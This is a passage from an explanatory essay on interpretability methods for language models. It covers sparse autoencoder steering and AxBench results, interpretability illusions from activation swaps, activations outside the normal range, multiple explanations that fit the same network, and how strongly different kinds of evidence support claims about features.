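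The selection of latents limits what this result can show. AxBench tested whether an autoencoder could steer towards each of 500 given concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether the latents with the best-matching names steered towards the concepts they were named for. An autoencoder could do well on the second test with a few dozen good latents among 131,000. Prompting also scored higher with the simpler names, so the absolute scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

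Other results from 2026 suggest that scores based on text remain an unreliable way to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents with the highest statistical scores were not the best choice for steering on several tasks. Latents with directions similar to a probe's often worked about as well as the top-scoring ones, perhaps because the autoencoder had split one feature among them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a coefficient used to select latents had the opposite sign to the latent's actual effect in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

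Steering methods without autoencoders have improved more. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains interventions to imitate how a prompt changes the activations, and its best version outperformed prompting at one of the AxBench layers in each Gemma model. In the smaller model, the answers included the concept more often but were noticeably less relevant to the question. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a method that scored 48% to 70% higher on AxBench than the best earlier steering technique it tested. Prompting still did better on AxBench, but the new method outperformed prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models.

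AxBench's broad conclusion that steering cannot compete with prompting is therefore out of date, and its low scores for autoencoder latents partly reflect poor names. But no autoencoder in these studies outperformed prompting on AxBench. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) adds that AxBench checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction-following, so a method could score well even if it changed the model's factual accuracy, for example.

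Better steering would still be limited evidence about what a latent represents. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can confirm a latent's "ground truth" label, because it tests a cause and does not depend on the quirks of one dataset. It does rule out labels that correlate with the latent's activity but have nothing to do with its effect. But a direction that makes a model write about baseball may ordinarily represent sport, summer or American culture, and strong steering may produce baseball because it is the most common topic in that category. The effect also depends on choices the experimenter makes. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found that steering Llama 3.1 8B was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context.

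### When a swap wakes a dormant pathway

Swapping can mislead, even though it might seem safer than steering because the new value comes from a real input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along a direction can change the output as expected even when the network does not use that direction to carry the information.

For example, a made-up network classifies cities as European or Asian. One layer's activation has two numbers, p and q. The number p is −5 for European cities and 5 for Asian ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. Changing q would change the output, but q is 0 for every city, so it makes no difference in normal use. The network gets its answer from another number, r, which reaches the output by a separate route and is −1 for European cities and 1 for Asian ones. The output is r + q, and the network answers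 "Asia" if this total is positive.

The activation is (−5, 0) for Paris and (5, 0) for Tokyo. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the readings are −3 and 3. Swapping the reading in Paris for the one in Tokyo gives

(−5, 0) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.4, 4.8).

Now q is 4.8 and r is still −1, so the output is 3.8 and the network answers "Asia". The swap works even though p is disconnected from the output and q never carries information about cities. It works because the direction combines p and q. The difference in p between the cities determines the size of the change along the direction, and that change also moves q away from zero.

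The network never uses this direction to distinguish European cities from Asian ones. The direction still passes both tests in Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature, because it predicts the continent perfectly and changing it changes the answer.

In this case, further tests would expose the mistake. Swapping p alone has no effect, and neither does swapping q alone, since q is 0 for both cities. Replacing the whole activation with the one for Tokyo has no effect either, because r still indicates Europe. If swapping part of an activation has a larger effect than swapping all of it, the part may be working through a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues argue that swapping can still be used, but that it needs additional evidence that the subspace is the one the model uses.

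Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so using it could lead researchers to reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces, but credit the examples with advancing the field.

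The reply weakens the case for calling every such subspace an illusion, but it does not remove the problem in the example. We can reject the direction in the example because we know that p does not affect the output and that q never varies. In a real model, a direction may be partly disconnected from the output and partly connected, and the connected part may vary only a little. It is then less clear whether the swap exaggerates a route that the model uses or creates a new one. Training the subspace on one set of inputs and testing it on quite different ones would help, but it would not always settle the question, because the swap in the example would work for every pair of cities.

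### Activations that no input produces

After the swap in the made-up network, the activation had a value of q that no city could produce. Huang and colleagues note that most possible interventions set activations to values that never occur, and they use swaps for this reason. A swap gives the chosen feature a value that occurs with some real input, but that value may never occur together with the rest of the activation.

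Steering can easily go further outside the normal range. In the example of Paris and Tokyo, readings along the direction were 3 and 8, and steering raised the reading to 13. Suppose the next layer has a neuron that outputs

ReLU(reading − 10).

If no city has a reading above 10, this neuron is always inactive in normal use. After steering, it outputs 3. The measured effect then includes the neuron's influence, even though the network doesn't normally use this neuron to handle cities. A researcher who saw the model start to write about islands might wrongly conclude that the direction stands for island nations.

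AxBench provides indirect evidence that strong interventions disturb more than the intended feature. For every method, increasing the steering strength made the model worse at following the instruction. In the earlier layers, increasing it far enough also reduced how much the concept appeared in the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage", and this damage makes steering less useful in a deployed model.

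Smaller changes avoid some of this damage but may have almost no effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, steering a latent by a quarter of its standard deviation changed the probability of the answer by a median of 0.02% to 0.09%. Replacing activations with an average can also reduce the damage. Makelov and colleagues did this in their study of names, using the average over sentences of the same form to keep information about grammar and remove information about who is who. But an average may not match the activations of any real sentence, just as the average of the points on a circle is its centre, which is not on the circle.

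No single strength is right for every purpose, so it is more informative to report the effect over a range of strengths and mark the range that occurs with ordinary inputs. An effect that appears only at five times the ordinary maximum shows what the direction can make the model do, but is weak evidence about its normal role.

### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even if every activation stayed within its normal range, interventions might not identify a unique explanation. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that fitted one small network equally well. An even smaller, made-up network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

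h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

One explanation is that the network counts the ones (h₁), checks whether both inputs are 1 (h₂), and subtracts 2h₂ from h₁. Another is that it calculates whether at least one input is 1 (h₁ − h₂) and whether both are (h₂), then subtracts the second result from the first. Both explanations give the correct output for all four pairs of inputs.

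Swaps don't distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0, and we give "both" the value it has when both inputs are 1. On the first explanation, we keep the count at 1, which sets the neurons to (1, 1), and the output should be 1 − 2 = −1. On the second, we keep "at least one" at 1, which sets the neurons to (2, 1), and the output should be 1 − 1 = 0. The network's output matches the prediction in both cases, and the same is true of every other swap.

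We could still reasonably prefer the second explanation because this particular swap gives the neurons values that a real input produces, while the first gives them values that never occur. But this choice relies on a preference for normal activations as well as the results of the swaps.

Many more explanations become possible if researchers can relate an algorithm to a network in any way they like. DAS and sparse autoencoders both rely on fixed directions or subspaces, but researchers could instead use any reversible function to translate activations into the algorithm's variables, make the swap there, and translate the result back. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, without limits on the translation, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations at each layer, and that suitable activations at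 each layer can produce every possible output.

These conditions suffice because an unrestricted translation can act as a lookup table. If every input has its own activation, the translation can assign that activation whatever values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. If a swap creates a combination of values that no input produces, the translation can map it to any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The translation, rather than the network, then implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues even matched algorithms to networks that could not do the task. This is possible because the test scores the output after a swap, and the translation can supply an activation that leads to the right output even if the network would never reach it on its own.

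Ordinary swaps still provide some evidence despite the theorem, because using a fixed direction gives a researcher far less freedom, and many proposed features fail, as the results from RAVEL show. But the strength of that evidence depends partly on assuming that the network stores its variables in directions or subspaces. Someone who doubts this linear representation hypothesis can't settle the matter by finding a more flexible translation that scores higher, because flexibility alone can raise the score.

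### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues rank evidence about features with a scheme from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. It has three levels, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | Question | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
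| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will extend to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

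Removal, steering and swapping are interventions, while names based on examples, matches with labels and probe accuracy are associations. For the stronger claim that a steering direction is a variable in the model's own computation, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the direction works on other kinds of input, affects only the intended concept, and combines properly with other parts of the computation.

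A researcher can find out exactly what a network would have produced if one activation had been different by running the same prompt again with that activation changed and everything else that feeds into the calculation held fixed. For questions like this, it seems too strict to say, as some researchers do, that ordinary swaps can't support counterfactual claims because such claims need a model of what stays fixed when one thing changes. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, we need to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm, and that is usually what the research is trying to discover.

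The evidence needed also depends on how the feature will be used. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right subspace, since related concepts can share it, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual features within that subspace. So a swap that makes the model place Paris in Asia and also changes the city's time zone might be good enough for steering but not for correcting one fact.

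Joshi and colleagues examined 50 interpretability papers to see how often researchers claim too much. They compared the level of evidence that the method behind each claim could provide with the level that the claim's wording implied. Of 185 claims, 53.5% used language stronger than the evidence supported, such as saying that a model "encodes" a property when a probe had only decoded it. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original judgements, and seven language models repeated the classification with only moderate agreement.

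The figure depends heavily on how one reads common words. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can recover the information, and "the circuit" to mean the one they found, not the only one. When Joshi and colleagues excluded claims whose only fault was such conventional wording, the share fell to 47%. The study measures how readers could misunderstand the claims, not how many of the findings are wrong.
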